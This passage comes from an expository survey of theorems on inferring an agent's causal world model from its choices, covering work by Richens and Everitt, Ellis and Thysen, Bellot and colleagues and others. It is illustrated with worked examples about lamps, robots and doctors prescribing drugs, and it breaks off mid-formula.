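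The ancestors include anything the agent observes before deciding, because it affects the utility through the decision. The observer can therefore distinguish Ada from Cal, who thinks the indicator draws its power straight from the mains, by letting each of them see the indicator, but not the lamp, before guessing. The observer announces that somebody will either force both lights on, with probability q, or keep the mains live and the supply off. The indicator then comes on. Ada thinks it would be dark if the supply were off, so she concludes that both lights were forced on and guesses "lit" however small q is. Cal thinks the indicator has a 90 per cent chance of being lit even with the supply off, so he guesses "dark" unless q is above about 47 per cent. Neither of them cares about the indicator itself, but both use it as evidence about the lamp, so their guesses reveal what they think powers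 it.

### Agents that make mistakes

Real agents don't always choose the best action, so Richens and Everitt also consider agents whose regret never exceeds some bound. Such an agent can choose either way when the two decisions are nearly equally good, so the point where it switches only narrows the probability to a range. In the example with X, suppose the observer sees a switch at q = 0.375 and knows only that the agent's regret is at most 0.05. The probability could then be anything from 0.76 to 0.84. If the regret can be as high as 0.1, the range is 0.72 to 0.88, twice as wide.

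Their second theorem extends this pattern to almost all diagrams. An observer can recover an approximate model from the choices of an agent with bounded regret, and the error in the model's probabilities grows linearly with the regret as long as the regret is small. The recovered model can miss weak effects. If forcing a variable changes the probability of X only from 0.80 to 0.83, an observer who allows for a regret of 0.05 can't be sure that the probability changes at all. Richens and Everitt draw an arrow only when the ranges for the two probabilities don't overlap, so the recovered graph may lack arrows but never contains a false one.

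A third theorem is the converse. Anyone with an approximately correct causal model can calculate low-regret policies for every shift, and for any other utility that depends on the same variables. So a good causal model contains the same information as a set of low-regret policies for all these shifts.

Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, one of which affected the other. They illustrate this with a doctor who prescribes pain relief to patients with either of two diseases that nobody can observe directly. The benefit of the drug depends on which diseases a patient has. If somebody cures one of the diseases throughout the population, the change in the doctor's prescriptions can reveal whether that disease was causing the other. In the simulation, the agent chose at random whenever both decisions satisfied the regret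 bound. The procedure still found the right graph in about 90 per cent of the environments when the bound was 30 per cent of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift.

That is a good result, but the test was fairly easy. There were only two possible graphs, so random guessing would have been right half the time. Random errors also tend to cancel out, because an agent that chooses at random near the switching point errs about equally often on either side of it. The simulation didn't include an agent that always erred in the same direction, which would mislead the observer more.

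### The exceptions

As in the causal hierarchy theorem, the exceptions have probability zero in a random draw. Richens and Everitt describe them as finely tuned cases in which a variable changes the variance of the utility but not its mean. An expected-utility maximiser's choices depend only on the mean, so they don't respond to the change.

Their own example doesn't quite work, because it violates the assumption that no single policy is best whatever the probabilities are. The utility is the decision plus a random quantity whose variance depends on X, so the largest available decision is always best. A gamble that the agent can accept or decline is a better example. If X = 0, the gamble pays 0 or 2 with equal chances. If X = 1, it loses 9 or pays 11 with equal chances. The average is 1 in both cases, so the agent accepts the gamble whichever value somebody forces on X. When the observer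 mixes in a forced loss, the agent also switches to declining at the same point for both values.

But the theorem allows any local intervention, and some of them reveal the difference. If somebody caps the winnings at 2, the gamble is still worth 1 when X = 0 but −3.5 when X = 1, so the agent now accepts in the first case and declines in the second. An observer therefore misses an effect on the variance alone only if they can force variables to fixed values but can't transform them.

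Exact ties in the utility survive every local intervention. Suppose the lamp can be dark, dim or bright, and the agent only has to guess whether it is lit. If a variable affects only whether a lit lamp is dim or bright, no guess will depend on it. Such ties have probability zero in a random draw, but people often build them into tasks because simple scoring rules treat many outcomes alike. A result that holds for "almost all" diagrams may therefore exclude many that people would use.

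The theorem also requires the agent to succeed under a very large set of shifts, which cover every variable in the environment, including those the agent never sees. Richens and Everitt expect agents that handle fewer shifts to reveal part of the model. At the other extreme, Bellot and colleagues derive bounds from behaviour in a single environment.

The restriction to decisions that don't affect the environment excludes most of what agents do. Richens and Everitt thought it could be dropped, since its main purpose was to simplify the proofs. *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation* extends the conclusion to decisions that work through other variables, as Ada's button does.

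### Agents that pursue goals over many steps

An observer can change the goal instead of the environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent always sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. Each action in each state has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state. The aim is to recover these transition probabilities.

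A goal may require the agent to take an action now, reach a state at the next time step, or reach a state eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of these requirements, or a choice between sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of requirements in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

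Suppose a robot can pull a lever that opens a gate 70 per cent of the time. The observer gives it a goal with two alternatives:

- beep first, then pull the lever ten times and have the gate open at most k times
- flash a light first, then pull the lever ten times and have the gate open more than k times

The robot's first action shows which alternative it is aiming for. If k is 6, the gate has a 35 per cent chance of opening at most 6 times in ten pulls, so a robot that chooses optimally flashes its light. If k is 7, the chance of at most 7 openings is 62 per cent, so it beeps. An observer who sees the robot switch from flashing to beeping between these two values of k can work out that the gate opens with a probability between about 0.645 and 0.741. With a hundred pulls instead of ten, the range would be about one percentage point wide.

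Each pull adds two steps to the goal, one for returning to the lever and one for the outcome, so ten pulls require a depth of 21. For goals of depth up to n, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true transition probability. For the gate and a depth of 201, this is 4.6 percentage points if the robot is optimal, and 6.5 if its failure rate is as high as 50 per cent. When the failure rate is small and the goals are deep, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to δ/√n plus 1/n. Even an agent that fails often must therefore encode an accurate model if it can manage deep enough goals at a fixed failure rate below 100 per cent.

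Richens and colleagues prove, however, that if an agent is short-sighted, meaning it is optimal only for goals that it must reach immediately after its first action, its policy sets no useful limits on any transition probability. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. Given two levers, it chooses the same lever whether they work 90 and 80 per cent of the time or 20 and 10 per cent.

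The guesser in Richens and Everitt's theorem also makes only one decision, yet it reveals exact probabilities because the observer announces a probability q that the guesser can compare them with. For the robot, the count of k successes in n pulls serves the same purpose. A short-sighted agent in a fixed environment only compares one unknown probability with another.

Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

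However, transition probabilities contain less causal information than a graph. They give the chance of each complete state following another, but not which parts of a state affect each other at the same moment. If X and Y change together, almost any transition probabilities are consistent with either X affecting Y or Y affecting X. An agent can therefore be optimal for every goal without knowing which is right, but it would need to know this to cope with somebody interfering with X. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

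### Agents that randomise or can't see the state

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent always sees the state and never chooses at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions. An agent that randomises still reveals the transition probabilities, but only if its failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent could toss a coin between beeping and flashing and then pursue the chosen alternative as well as possible. It would succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, but its first action would reveal nothing.

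The result for agents that can't see the state is stranger, because it holds even if all the states look the same to the agent. There is no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the lever and pull it as often as the goal requires. Only the first decision, between the two alternatives, takes any knowledge. The result also depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. Cifuentes points out that if the goals are stated only in terms of what the agent observes, and everything looks the same, an agent can be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. This is a serious limit in practice, because we usually judge agents by results that somebody can observe.

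Cifuentes also uses simpler goals, and needs to ask only whether the agent would rather aim for r successes in a row or s failures in a row. The original proof uses goals that allow successes and failures in any order, so the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the number of pulls. A robot that knows the gate opens 70 per cent of the time prefers to aim for three successes rather than one failure, because three successes have a probability of 0.7³, or 0.343, and one failure has a probability of 0.3. But it prefers one failure to four successes, which have a probability of 0.24. From these two choices alone, we can infer that the gate's probability of opening is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

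### Agents that are competent at only some goals

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent is competent at every goal. They consider deterministic agents whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state. They prove that if such an agent is less than optimal, then for any failure rate below 100 per cent, it does worse than that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls compound over successive steps, so an agent that is 95 per cent as likely as the best one to complete each step is less than half as likely to complete fourteen in a row.

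They also prove that an agent's policy can fit the wrong model on goals where the agent performs poorly. Suppose the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible by more than a fraction γ on every goal in some set. For any δ smaller than γ, there is a different model of the environment in which the same policy falls short by at most δ on all those goals. For example, a robot always takes the left corridor, which gets it to its destination 40 per cent of the time, although the right corridor would do so 90 per cent of the time. In a model where the right corridor also works 40 per cent of the time, the robot's policy is optimal. An observer who assumed that the robot was competent could therefore settle on that model and underestimate the right corridor's success rate by 50 percentage points.

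The mismatch that the theorem guarantees is much smaller than this. It is a difference of more than

(γ − δ) · P* / ((2 − δ) · n)

in at least one transition probability, where P* is the best possible chance of success and n is the depth of the goals. With γ = 0.5, δ = 0.1, P* = 0.9 and n = 10, this comes to about 2 percentage points. So the theorem doesn't show that the recovered model must be badly wrong. It shows that behaviour can't rule out a wrong one. It also leaves open why the agent failed, since the robot might believe that the corridors are equally good, or know that they aren't and plan badly.

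Lu and colleagues propose certifying one transition at a time. If an agent does well on a set of goals that depend only on the probability that the lever opens the gate, its behaviour must fit that probability with an error of the order of 1/n plus δ, even if it is wrong about other transitions. They tested this in a maze with 625 positions. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it often got stuck in loops. The method is useful for auditing an agent but not for learning about an unknown environment, because it compares the agent's behaviour with the true transition probability, which the observer must already know or be able to estimate well.

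### The environment's model and the agent's own

All these theorems can recover a model of the environment because they assume that the agent succeeds in it. Richens and colleagues contrast this with representation theorems such as Savage's or Halpern and Piermont's, which fit a model to an agent's preferences whether or not the model matches the world. They note that one could assign a model and a utility even to an agent that acts completely at random, but could infer nothing from them about what the agent had learned.

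Recovering the agent's own model, which may be false, requires a different assumption. Richens and colleagues suppose that the agent does nearly as well as possible by that model's standards. The same procedure then recovers the model, with the same limits on the error. They acknowledge that this assumes the agent has a model and acts consistently with it.

The same substitution works for the switching method, because the only things the observer feeds into it are the utility and the choices. Suppose the panel is wired as Ada believes, and the observer applies the method to Ben:

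| Announced shift | True chance that the lamp is lit | Ben's guess | Chance inferred from Ben's switching point |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 45% | dark | 45% |
| force the indicator on | 45% | lit | 90% |
| force the indicator off | 45% | dark | 8% |

The procedure returns Ben's model, including the false arrow from the indicator to the supply. His answers are consistent with each other, so nothing in them suggests a mistake. An observer who assumed only that Ben was consistent would correctly conclude that he believes the real panel works this way, but one who took him for a competent agent would wrongly conclude that it does.

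Ben's mistake shows only when somebody forces the indicator on and looks at the lamp. His guess of "lit" is then right 45 per cent of the time, whereas "dark" would be right 55 per cent of the time, so his regret is 0.1. His regret is zero in the other two rows of the table, so an observer who checked only those would think he was doing as well as anyone could.

This limits the use of competent agents as a source of knowledge about the world. Measuring an agent's regret requires knowing how well the best policy would do, which takes either a model of the environment or many experiments. An observer with neither must take the agent's competence on trust. Consistency is easier to check. The advantage of one decision over another changes linearly with q, so an agent choosing between two decisions should switch at most once as q rises. An agent that switches more than once isn't maximising expected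 utility under any fixed model, though an agent that passes this check may still have a false model.

### How many queries would be enough

The theorems assume that the observer can see the agent's choice under each of infinitely many mixtures of shifts, but in practice the observer can ask only a limited number of questions. Richens and Everitt's algorithm draws values of q at random and counts how often the agent makes each decision. It needs about 10,000 draws to locate a single switching point to within roughly half a percentage point. If the agent is optimal, the observer can instead keep halving the interval that contains the switching point, which locates it to within a tenth of a percentage point in ten questions.

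The harder problem is the number of switching points. To find the direct causes of a variable, the observer varies all the others in every combination. With n two-valued variables, this requires n × 2^(n − 1) probabilities. The panel's four variables (mains, supply, lamp and indicator) require 32, so about 320 questions would be enough. Twenty variables require more than 10 million probabilities, which would take over 100 million questions.

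Most of these questions may be unnecessary. If no variable has more than two direct causes, a model with twenty variables contains at most 80 separate probabilities. Each answer is a choice between two decisions, so it carries at most one bit of information, and finding 80 probabilities to within a tenth of a percentage point takes at least about 800 questions. An observer who didn't know the graph would need more questions to find the direct causes, and still more if the agent made mistakes near its switching points. How close an observer can get to 800 under those conditions is an open question. It is part of a larger question that Levine puts to mathematicians about how much of an agent's goals and beliefs we can recover from its behaviour.

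## The view that choices reveal only part of the causal graph

Richens and Everitt's observer changes the agent's environment, whereas Ellis and Thysen, in *Subjective Causality in Choice*, change the data the agent reads. Their agent controls only one variable and cares about only one other, like an employee who chooses how hard to work and cares only about pay. An observer who sees her choices after every possible dataset can recover only part of her causal graph, because the rest does not affect her choices, whatever the data.

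### An agent who reads data through a graph

Spiegler (2016), in *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, introduced this kind of agent to explain how people misread correlations. She has a causal graph in mind and a table of long-run frequencies, which covers past actions and everything that went with them. She has no fixed beliefs about how strong the effects are. For each variable, she looks up how often it takes each value given the values of its direct causes, and then multiplies these frequencies together:

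q_R(x | do(a)) = Π_j q(x_j | x_R(j))

Here q is a frequency in the data, R is her graph, and R(j) is the set of direct causes of variable j in R. The product covers every variable except the action, which she holds at a. Summing over the variables she doesn't care about gives her predicted chance of each outcome. She always calculates correctly, but if her graph is wrong, she will mistake some correlations for effects or overlook real effects.

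Ellis and Thysen assume that the action an agent chooses most often is the one with the highest predicted expected utility. The observer doesn't know her causal graph, her utility or even which variable she cares about.

They also restrict the agent to "perfect" graphs, in which any two direct causes of the same variable have an arrow between them. Suppose an alarm rings when exactly one of two lights is on, and the lights nearly always go on and off together, each being on half the time. An agent who thinks that both lights affect the alarm but that the lights are unconnected will treat them as independent and predict that the alarm rings half the time, although it hardly ever does. A perfect graph rules out this kind of mistake. The main result of *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions be Systematically Fooled?* (Spiegler 2016) is that an agent's forecasts are never systematically biased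 if and only if her graph is perfect.

However, the restriction excludes many ordinary beliefs. A farmer who thinks the harvest depends on rain and fertiliser, and that neither affects the other, has an imperfect graph. So does Ada if the data include the state of the bulb, because she thinks the lamp needs both power and a working bulb. Ellis and Thysen say similar methods work for imperfect graphs but are tedious.

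### Two doctors with the same data

Their main example is about Alzheimer's disease. Two features of the brain, amyloid plaques and neurofibrillary tangles, accompany the disease, and a doctor has invented data on 80 patients:

| Plaque | Tangles | Patients | Share healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 30 | 60% |
| yes | no | 10 | 70% |
| no | yes | 10 | 20% |
| yes | yes | 30 | 30% |

Overall, 50 per cent of the patients without plaque are healthy, compared with 40 per cent of those with it. But among patients with tangles, and also among those without, the share who are healthy is ten percentage points higher for patients with plaque. Plaque looks bad overall because patients with plaque are three times as likely to have tangles. Half of the patients took drug a, after which almost nobody has plaque, and half took drug b, after which almost everybody does.

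Dora thinks that the drugs affect both plaque and tangles, that tangles also affect plaque, and that both affect health. She therefore uses the share of patients with tangles under each drug, which is about a quarter for a and three quarters for b. Her predicted chances of health are:

- drug a: 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5
- drug b: 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.4

Eli's graph is the same except that the arrow between tangles and treatment points the other way. He thinks that tangles influenced which drug past patients received, so changing the drug won't change the tangles. He uses the overall share of patients with tangles, which is one half:

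- drug a: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4
- drug b: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5

Dora prescribes a and Eli prescribes b, so a drug company could tell them apart from their prescriptions. More data of this kind wouldn't settle which of them is right, because their graphs fit any dataset equally well. Ellis and Thysen suggest that Dora and Eli may simply disagree about whether the tangles were measured before or after the treatment.

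### Which graphs produce the same choices

The main theorem uses the concepts of a confounder and a minimal path. A confounder is a variable that the agent believes directly affects both the action and one of the action's direct effects, where that effect is the outcome or leads to it. In Eli's graph, tangles are a confounder because they affect both the treatment and the plaque. A minimal path is a chain of arrows that starts at the action or a confounder, ends at the outcome, and doesn't pass through the action or any confounder along the way. It also can't be shortened by skipping a step.

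Ellis and Thysen prove that two perfect graphs give the same choices for every dataset, with the same utility, exactly when they have

- the same outcome variable
- the same confounders
- the same minimal paths from the action, and from each confounder, to the outcome

*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* calls such graphs prediction-equivalent. Dora's minimal paths both run from treatment to health, one through plaque and the other through tangles. Eli's run from treatment through plaque to health and from tangles directly to health.

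Here are two doctors whom no dataset can separate. Fay thinks that the drugs affect plaque and that plaque affects health, and she gives tangles no role. Gus agrees that the drugs affect only plaque directly, but he thinks that plaque harms health partly by causing tangles. Gus's predicted chance of an outcome h under drug a is

Σ_p q(p | a) · Σ_t q(t | p) · q(h | p, t)

where p and t are the levels of plaque and tangles. The product q(t | p) · q(h | p, t) is the frequency of t and h together among patients with plaque level p. Adding this up over t leaves q(h | p), so the formula becomes

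Σ_p q(p | a) · q(h | p)

which is Fay's prediction. The table gives the same result. Among patients with plaque, a quarter have no tangles and three quarters have them, so Gus calculates 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.4. Fay just looks up the share of patients with plaque who are healthy, which is 40 per cent.

Ellis and Thysen call this a version of Occam's razor, because only the simplest causal chains matter. But the agent may believe in the complicated ones too. Gus, for example, thinks that tangles matter, but his choices would be the same if he didn't.

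Dora's choices also don't reveal which way the arrow between plaque and tangles points. If she thought that plaque caused tangles, instead of the reverse, she would still predict health from how often each combination of the two occurs under each drug, so she would make the same choices. An agent's choices don't reveal what it thinks the outcome causes, either. Ada thinks that the supply powers the indicator, but if she thought that light from the lamp set it off, she would make the same choices about the button.

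### Recovering the paths

An observer can find the minimal paths by giving the agent data in which some variables are independent of others. When a variable is independent of its supposed causes, the agent estimates that they have no effect on it. If every path she believes in depends on that effect, she will think all actions equally good.

Ellis and Thysen call a set of variables a separator if the agent is indifferent between her actions whenever that set is independent of everything else. They prove that a set is a separator exactly when every minimal path from the action to the outcome passes through it. If there are no confounders, the tests for plaque and for tangles have these results:

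| The doctor thinks the drugs work | Plaque independent of everything else | Tangles independent of everything else |
|---|---|---|
| through plaque only | indifferent | prefers one drug |
| through tangles only | prefers one drug | indifferent |
| through each separately | prefers one drug | prefers one drug |
| through plaque, which causes tangles | indifferent | indifferent |
| through tangles, which cause plaque | indifferent | indifferent |

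The last two rows are the same, so the observer needs another test to find the order of the steps. In this test, the observer makes just two of the variables on the path independent of each other. If this alone makes the agent indifferent, the two are neighbours on the path, or "adjacent" in Ellis and Thysen's terms.

Suppose half the patients have plaque, half are healthy, and the two are unrelated. Tangles appear in almost exactly those patients who are ill and have no plaque. A doctor who thinks that tangles cause plaque and plaque causes illness is indifferent, because plaque is unrelated to health. A doctor who thinks that plaque causes tangles, and that only tangles cause illness, sees that half the patients without plaque have tangles, that nobody with tangles is healthy, and that two thirds of the patients without tangles are. She predicts a one in three chance of health without plaque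 and a two in three chance with it, so she prefers the drug that leaves more plaque. (Ellis and Thysen's text has her prefer the other drug, but their formula gives this one.)

Adjacency also reveals which variable the agent cares about, because the outcome is at the end of every path and so has only one neighbour. To find confounders, the observer looks for a variable that is not on any path from the action but affects the agent's choice when it is the only variable correlated with the action.

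The observer needs only finitely many datasets if they are well chosen. In a badly chosen dataset, the agent might be indifferent because the effects along two paths cancel out. When there are no confounders, Ellis and Thysen prevent this by choosing datasets in which the variables outside the tested set move together. With three variables and two equally common drugs, it is enough that more than 88.5 per cent of the patients on one drug have the highest value of every variable outside the set, and more than 88.5 per cent of those on the other have the lowest value of every such variable.

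The number of tests is finite but can be large. Three variables besides the action form seven sets to test, and twenty form more than a million. Each test also depends on exact indifference, which is hard to establish from choices. An observer who sees a doctor choose each drug about half the time can't rule out that she slightly prefers one.

According to *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, a 2025 version of the theory needs only one dataset if the observer knows the agent's utility and the agent's errors follow the logit rule. Under this rule, the ratio of two choices' frequencies depends only on the difference in their expected utility, so it shows how much better the agent thinks one is than the other. The rival graphs must still make different predictions on that dataset. For example, the Alzheimer's data wouldn't distinguish Dora from Fay, because both predict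 about 0.5 for drug a and 0.4 for drug b.

### When the agent's choices produce the data

So far the observer has supplied the data. But a doctor may learn from her own patients, and then her prescriptions affect the correlations she sees. In what Spiegler calls a personal equilibrium, an agent's choices produce data that justify those choices when she interprets the data using her causal graph.

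Spiegler's best-known example is the Dieter's Dilemma, which he also presents in Spiegler (2017), in *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution*. A dietary supplement suppresses a harmless symptom of a disease but does nothing about the disease. The dieter thinks that the symptom causes the disease. Suppose she has the disease half the time, and the symptom appears whenever she has the disease and hasn't taken the supplement. If she takes it a fraction λ of the time, the chance of disease is 1 when she has the symptom and λ/(1 + λ) when she doesn't. She thinks the supplement prevents a symptom that would otherwise appear half the time, so she estimates that it reduces her risk of disease by

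½ × (1 − λ/(1 + λ)) = 1 / (2(1 + λ))

The more often she takes the supplement, the less effective it seems, because she has the disease on more of her symptom-free days. If avoiding the disease is worth 1 and the supplement costs 0.3, she ends up taking it two thirds of the time. She thinks it reduces her risk of disease by 30 percentage points, which is just worth the cost, but it doesn't reduce her risk at all.

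A wrong graph can also be self-confirming. Ellis and Thysen describe a doctor who, like Fay, thinks treatment affects health only through plaque. She makes errors according to the logit rule, with a utility of 30 for a healthy patient and 0 for an ill one. Drug b makes everybody healthy but always leaves plaque. Under drug a, half the patients have plaque and are ill, and three quarters of the rest are healthy, so 37.5 per cent are healthy overall.

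If she mostly prescribes b, nearly all the patients she sees with plaque are healthy, so she concludes that plaque is good for them and keeps prescribing b. If she mostly prescribes a, nearly all the patients she sees with plaque are ill, so she thinks b would be very harmful. The few patients who get b are all healthy, but she never compares the two drugs' results directly, because she thinks only plaque matters.

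The share of her prescriptions that are for a can settle at about 3 per cent or at more than 99.9 per cent. A third equilibrium, at 34 per cent, is unstable because a small move in either direction changes her data in a way that pushes her further away. Two doctors with the same graph and utility can therefore have opposite habits, and an observer who saw only the habits might think that their graphs or goals differed.

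The available options also affect the data. In another example, Ellis and Thysen's doctor has the same graph but a utility of only 6 for a healthy patient, and there are three drugs that each leave half the patients healthy. The first always leaves plaque. With the second, patients with plaque are healthy and those without it are ill, and with the third, the reverse is true. When only the first two drugs are available, plaque seems to be good for people, so the doctor prescribes the second drug, which leaves less of it, only about 16 per cent of the time. Adding the third drug removes the correlation, so she prescribes each drug a third of the time. Adding an alternative therefore roughly doubles the second drug's share, which can't happen in standard models where each option has a fixed value plus a random error.

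The theory still makes testable predictions. If two drugs have the same effect on every variable that the doctor thinks they affect directly, she must prescribe them equally often, whatever their other effects. Ellis and Thysen give a full set of such conditions for agents who learn from their own data and believe there are no confounders.

### What the tests require of the agent

Halpern and Piermont, like Schenone, vary the interventions offered to the agent, many of which nobody could carry out. Ellis and Thysen's agent only has to choose between ordinary actions, which is more realistic, but the observer has to control everything the agent knows about their effects. The agent must believe each dataset and ignore what she learned elsewhere. An experimenter might achieve this with an unfamiliar disease and invented figures, but a practising doctor would be less likely to accept a table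 in which plaque is unrelated to every other variable.

The theory also assumes that the agent never revises her graph, and the tests rely heavily on this. Suppose an agent believes that nothing affects her action, and the data fit her graph. Then her predicted chance of health under a drug is the share of patients on that drug who are healthy. Any two such graphs that both fit the data give the same predictions, so the observer can separate them only with data that contradict at least one. To pass the plaque test, for example, Fay has to call two drugs equally good even though the table she is looking at shows that patients on one do better and that plaque is unrelated to anything. Dora and Eli are easier to separate because Eli believes in a confounder, so the data can fit both of their graphs while their predictions differ.

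The evidence is mixed on whether people would hold on to a graph like this. Ellis and Thysen cite the psychologist Steven Sloman's view that causal explanations soon become independent of the data that gave rise to them. But Ambuehl and Thysen (2025), in *Choice with Competing Models*, found that many people readily reject causal models that contradict the data. In an earlier version of that experiment, three fifths of the subjects did so consistently, and tripling the rewards didn't improve the results. The experimenters supplied these models, though, and people may be more attached to their own. If an agent changed her mind partway through the tests, the observer might combine answers based on different graphs into a graph she never held.

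The restriction to perfect graphs also affects what the observer can conclude about confounders. The prediction formula leaves out the causes of the action, so an arrow into the action never changes a prediction by itself. Suppose a doctor thinks that tangles and drugs both affect plaque, but that tangles had no influence on past prescriptions. She would make the same choices as Eli for every dataset, even though her graph is imperfect because it has no arrow between two causes of plaque. These choices therefore show only that a doctor adjusts for tangles. To infer that the doctor also believes tangles influenced past treatment, the observer must assume that the graph is perfect.

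The parts of a graph that choices don't reveal could matter a great deal if the agent gained new options. Suppose somebody invents a procedure that removes tangles without affecting plaque. In the Alzheimer's data, 45 per cent of patients are healthy. Fay thinks that tangles don't affect health, so she expects the procedure to leave this figure unchanged. Gus expects it to rise to 65 per cent, because he thinks that without tangles 70 per cent of the half with plaque and 60 per cent of the half without it would be healthy. Their choices between drugs can't reveal this disagreement, because both think that the drugs act only through plaque.

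## The view that behaviour in one environment leaves a range of models

Somebody who had only watched Fay and Gus prescribe drugs couldn't predict which of them would recommend the new procedure for removing tangles. Bellot and colleagues study this kind of prediction, in which an observer watches an agent in one environment and tries to predict what it will do after a shift. Richens and Everitt's observer can try out any number of shifts, but this one has to predict the agent's decision in advance. Many models usually fit the observed behaviour, so Bellot and colleagues' theorems give the range of preferences that those models allow, and show when that range is narrow enough to rule out a decision.

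### The agent's model and the environment

Bellot and colleagues use two structural causal models with the same variables. One describes the environment, and the other represents the agent's beliefs about it. The variables include the agent's decision, anything it observes before deciding, and its utility, which runs from 0 to 1. The observer can see this utility. The agent maximises expected utility under its own model.

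Grounding means that, for each decision, the two models give every combination of values the same probability. The observer can measure these probabilities from a long record of decisions and their results, so the compatible set contains every model that reproduces the record. The record has to cover all the decisions, including those the agent thinks are bad. An agent that always made its favourite decision would leave no data on the others, so the method suits agents that explore for a while before settling on one decision.

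The set of compatible models is infinite, but the observer only needs to know what these models imply about the agent's preferences. The preference gap between two decisions is the expected utility of the first minus that of the second, according to the agent's model of the environment after the shift. If the gap is positive in every compatible model, the agent won't choose the second. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can exclude at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can exclude all but one.

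Suppose that across the compatible models, expected utility ranges from 0.6 to 0.8 for drug A, 0.5 to 0.7 for drug B, and 0.1 to 0.3 for drug C. The agent is weakly predictable because it won't choose C, but not strongly predictable because it might choose either A or B. With only two options, weak and strong predictability are the same.

### Two models that fit the same data

The agent in their main example is an AI system that gives each patient treatment 0 or treatment 1. The outcome is 1 if the treatment succeeds and 0 if it fails. Blood pressure, which also takes the values 0 and 1, affects the outcome. A hidden factor, which stands for things like fitness and attitudes to health, divides the patients into five equally common cases. The last four columns of the table show what two different models predict if somebody sets every patient's blood pressure to 1:

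| Case | Usual blood pressure | Usual outcome, treatment 0 | Usual outcome, treatment 1 | Model A, treatment 0 | Model A, treatment 1 | Model B, treatment 0 | Model B, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

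The two models agree about the usual blood pressure and outcomes, so they also agree on each treatment's usual success rate. The rate is 60 per cent for treatment 1 and 40 per cent for treatment 0, so the agent prescribes treatment 1 under either model.

Now suppose the patients start taking a second drug that sets their blood pressure to 1. This changes nothing in cases 1 and 4, but the models differ on cases 2, 3 and 5. Treatment 1 is better under Model A, by 0.8 to 0.2, while treatment 0 is better under Model B, by 0.8 to 0.4. The agent will therefore keep prescribing treatment 1 if it has Model A and switch if it has Model B. No amount of data from the original environment would show which it will do.

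### The range of the preference gap

These are only two of the compatible models, so the observer still has to work out what range of outcomes the others allow. For 40 per cent of the patients (cases 1 and 4), blood pressure is 1 anyway, so setting it to 1 makes no difference and the observed outcomes still apply. For the other 60 per cent, the observer can't tell from the record what would happen, and the treatment might succeed for all of them or none. The same reasoning gave the range of 40.5 to 95.5 per cent for Ada's lamp.

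Treatment 1 succeeds in both case 1 and case 4, which is 40 per cent of patients, so its expected utility after the shift is between 0.4 and 1.0. Treatment 0 succeeds only in case 4, so its expected utility is between 0.2 and 0.8. The two can vary independently because how patients respond to one treatment in a model doesn't constrain how they respond to the other. Treatment 1's advantage is therefore between 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. Since this range includes both positive and negative values, the observer can't exclude either treatment.

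Model B is at the bottom of the range. Model A's gap is 0.6, below the maximum of 0.8. For a model to reach 0.8, treatment 1 would have to succeed, and treatment 0 fail, for every patient whose blood pressure the drug changes.

The method is much older than its application to agents. Robins in 1989 and Manski in 1990 used it to bound the effects of treatments, and Balke and Pearl extended it in 1997 to trials in which some patients don't follow their assigned treatment. Bellot and colleagues apply it to an agent's beliefs about how the world responds, rather than to the world's actual response.

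### When the observer can exclude a decision

Their first theorem gives the exact condition for excluding a decision when the shift sets some variables to fixed values. In the simplest case, the utility is 0 or 1 and the agent observes nothing before it decides. The observer can then exclude treatment a in favour of treatment b if and only if

P_b(Z = z, Y = 1) + P_a(Z = z, Y = 0) > 1

Here P_b gives the recorded frequencies under treatment b, Z = z is the value the shift imposes, and Y is the outcome. The left side adds the share of patients who have this value without the shift and recover under b to the share who have it without the shift and don't recover under a. In the medical example, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 for excluding treatment 0, and 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 for excluding treatment 1.

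The sum can exceed 1 only if the value is already common. When a share p of patients has it under either treatment, b's success rate among those patients must exceed a's by more than (1 − p)/p. With p = 0.4 the difference would have to exceed 150 percentage points, which is impossible, so no outcomes in the medical example could have made the agent predictable. With p = 0.8 a difference of more than 25 points is enough. A record therefore helps predict an agent's response to an intervention only when the intervention gives every case a value that most cases already had.

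If the agent makes an observation c before it decides, the observer has to compare two fractions. The lowest possible expected utility of b is

E_b[Y | c, z] · P_b(c, z) / (P_b(c, z) + 1 − P_b(z))

and the highest possible expected utility of a is

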